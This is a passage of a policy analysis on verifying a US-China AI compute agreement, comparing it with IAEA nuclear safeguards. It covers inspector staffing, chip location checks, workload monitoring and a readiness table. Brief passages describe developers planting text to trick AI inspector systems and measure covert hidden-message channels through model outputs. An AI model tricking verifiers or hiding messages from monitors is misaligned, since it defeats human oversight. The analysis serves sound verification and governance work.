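The nuclear inspections that Fist uses for comparison are much bigger jobs than checking a chip. The IAEA reports more than 3,000 verification activities in the field in 2024, at more than 1,300 sites. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the agency's inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023 on a similar number of activities, or nearly five days for each. If each inspector can spend 100 days a year in the field, that work takes 140 inspectors. One person could do 10,000 ten-minute chip checks in about a year. If each check took as long as an average IAEA activity, 10,000 of them would take 47,000 days.

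Even with this effort, the IAEA can rule out secret nuclear activity in only some countries. In 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states. Of those with full safeguards agreements, 137 had also accepted the additional agreement that lets it look for undeclared sites. It concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of these 137 states. For another 61, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it had not finished assessing whether they had any undeclared material. An AI inspectorate would have the same difficulty ruling out hidden sites, and finding them would be its most important task under the reference rule.

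The IAEA's method of allocating effort would transfer fairly well to AI. Its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains that analysts list the routes by which a state could obtain material for a weapon, estimate how long each would take, and set higher detection goals for the quickest routes and the most sensitive material. Analysts at an AI inspectorate could likewise compare diverting registered chips, buying unregistered ones and disguising a run inside a declared data centre. They would need shorter time categories, though, because the IAEA's shortest covers anything up to two years and a forbidden training run could be over in a month.

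Even the IAEA has strained budgets and a growing workload, according to its *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026). Its regular budget pays for inspections, but developing new equipment and methods depends heavily on voluntary and in-kind contributions. The document lists 17 top-priority capabilities for which the agency wants outside support. A treaty body modelled on the IAEA would therefore have inspectors but might have no one responsible for developing their tools. Encouragingly, the United States and China both run programmes to support the agency's safeguards work, so each has some experience of contributing to a shared inspection system.

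The body that monitors the nuclear test ban had an annual verification budget of about $100 million in 2020. That is about five times Milton's upper estimate of the total ever spent on technical research into AI verification.

### Finding people to inspect

Inspectors would need only modest training to count chips, but those who read a developer's code to decide whether a job is training or inference would need skills that AI companies pay a great deal for. International nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000–130,000 a year, and senior machine-learning engineers at the leading developers earn $500,000 to $3 million, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the chemical weapons treaty, has about 100 inspectors. Hiring 100 AI inspectors at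 the bottom of the engineers' range would cost $50 million a year.

Pay is not the only obstacle to hiring and keeping inspectors. Scher and Thiergart suggested that inspectors who learn secrets live at the data centre with little contact with home, which few well-paid engineers would want to do. Without some such restriction, developers would worry that an inspector might take their methods to a competitor. The chemical weapons body already loses experienced staff because it limits them to seven years of service.

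Continuous monitoring takes far more people than occasional visits. Under the 1987 missile treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside one Soviet factory for thirteen years. If each data centre needed as many, 100 data centres would take 3,000 inspectors, thirty times the number who enforce the chemical weapons treaty.

Software could do some of the verification. IFP describes *AI inspectors*, systems that would read a developer's private records, report only whether there was a breach, and then wipe their memory. The developer could try to plant text that tricks such a system into giving the wrong answer. IFP expects a constant contest between the two sides and recommends combining several methods.

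National agencies are no better staffed for verification than international ones. In 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces chip export controls, had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia and a total budget of $191 million, according to Grunewald and Fist. Chinese law and a US-China agreement reportedly limited its investigations inside China. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, reports that the administration has asked for $450 million for 2027, which would still not close the gap. She considers using independent auditors, but the bureau has no system for accrediting them.

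### What is ready to use

Location checks are the furthest along. IAPS estimates that a software system based on signal delay would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Using existing cloud servers, as the H100 demonstration did, might explain part of the difference. Both figures are small compared with the price of the chips. Avellar says the method gives little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. She suggests using it to flag suspicious cases first, then following up with a video tour or a visit. An owner could fake the video with AI, so a suspicious case between rival states would probably need a visit.

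Checking what the chips do is less advanced. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes three standards for inference-only monitoring, and argues that at least one of them must be met to be confident of slowing training substantially. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give a rough idea of how far off each one is:

- *Account for more than 95 per cent of computation.* Kimpson and colleagues reached about 94 per cent on older chips, but only with re-running and every other restriction they considered in place.
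- *Wipe the memory every few minutes.* Amodo's early test took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped.
- *Re-run outputs so that hidden messages can use less than 0.01 per cent of the channel.* Cankaya and colleagues estimated that about 0.1 bits per token could still get through, against 17 bits with no checks. If the standard refers to that ratio, 0.6 per cent remains, about sixty times too much.

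Kimpson's measurements suggest that the first gap is small, but they come from a laboratory, not a data centre whose owner is trying to cheat. The third gap may close soonest because there is software that repeats inference exactly. The network gateway meant to combine such checks is still a proposal, and *If you can't trust then verify* cites Cankaya's own warning that many pieces need extensive work.

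The table below grades each component. "Deployable" means existing methods would work once governments gave permission and paid for staff. "Prototype" means somebody has tested a version, but not at full scale against a state. "Concept" means only designs or proposals exist.

| Component | Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Deployable for declared chips; concept for a complete world register | CNAS costed a register and random checks in 2023; estimates of smuggling still vary more than tenfold |
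| Location | Deployable with a willing owner; prototype against a state | Nvidia's tool covers more than 100,000 chips; an owner might extract a chip's key |
| Workload checks | Prototype | Tests on single chips and small models; Amodo was still building its rack-scale pilot in August 2026 |
| Undeclared sites | Deployable for the very largest; concept for small ones | Scher and Thiergart think a verifier might reliably find 50,000 chips together, but not 5,000 |
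| Inspectors | Concept | Nuclear and chemical inspectorates offer models; nobody is known to have recruited AI inspectors |
| An institution | Concept | IFP finds no organisation with a mandate to have the technology ready |

IFP is more critical of the technology and says that most promising methods have not yet become working prototypes. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as working. A sensor that recognises training on one chip is a real result, but a negotiator could not yet use it to check a data centre.

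### Could governments manage with inspectors alone?

AI Frontiers argues that none of this should delay an agreement, because the whole-lab inspection it proposes could verify compliance now. Most companies already log their experiments and computing jobs, and many record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could use these records and question staff. AI Frontiers argues that inspectors could enforce even quite detailed rules, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research by themselves, a limit on how long they may work unattended, or limits on *post-training*, the training that follows pre-training.

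A large training run at a known company uses many chips for months and involves many people, so an inspector based in the building with access to the job queue would probably notice one. The combination of inspections and existing chip features that Fist describes could be ready within a year, though he expects it to be very brittle. IFP accepts that large-scale inspections or shutdowns could support an agreement today, with intelligence agencies doing much of the work.

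How well such a regime would enforce the reference rule depends on the threshold and on how many chips stay hidden. At the speed assumed earlier, a secret project would need this long to reach each threshold:

| Hidden chips | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 1 month | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 140,000 | 2 days | 3 weeks | 7 months |

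A crude regime could therefore support a limit of 10^27 if inspectors and intelligence agencies kept the number of hidden chips in the low tens of thousands. It could not support a limit of 10^25, because a cheat could exceed that limit with few chips in a short time. According to AI Frontiers, governments would find hidden projects by comparing chipmakers' production and sales records with declared chips, backed up by satellite images and electricity data. That should work fairly well for new chips but, judging by the smuggling estimates, much less well for chips that dealers have already resold through shell companies.

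Other simple rules would be feasible. Inspectors can use site visits and satellite images to confirm that a named data centre is switched off or that nobody is building a new one. They could also confirm that engineers have removed the fast links that a site needs for large-scale training. Scher and Thiergart thought such limits could be working within a year.

Inspectors may be less able to verify rules about the purpose of research, though AI Frontiers is confident that they could. They can tell safety training from work that makes a model more capable if the work logs are honest. But the company writes the logs, and a government that wanted to cheat could order the company's staff to describe forbidden work as safety research. Inspectors could still measure whether the model had become more capable, which would catch large improvements but not small ones. A military project outside the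 inspected companies would escape these checks unless intelligence agencies found it.

The regime would also give up on the verifier's third question, how to protect secrets. AI Frontiers replies that states can already steal most of what inspectors would see, through hacking, bribery and staff who change jobs. But theft is slower and less complete than full inspection, and companies can spend money to prevent it. IFP estimates that American developers lead Chinese ones by about eight months. Chinese inspectors with access to the code and work logs could remove much of that lead, so the US government would probably accept the regime only if it feared the technology more than losing the race.

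Verification that relies mostly on people on site also stops when they have to leave. The IAEA (2026) suspended all field verification in Iran in February because of the military conflict. By June it had since carried out one routine inspection, at the Bushehr power plant, and none at other declared sites. A few months without inspectors would be long enough for a large training run. Tamper-proof devices that kept recording would at least give returning inspectors records to check, if the host had not interfered with them.

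AI Frontiers expects that a slowdown enforced by inspectors would give the United States and China years to develop better methods. This is a good reason to accept a crude verification regime at first. The two governments would still have to hire engineers to develop those methods, and could begin before agreeing on anything else.
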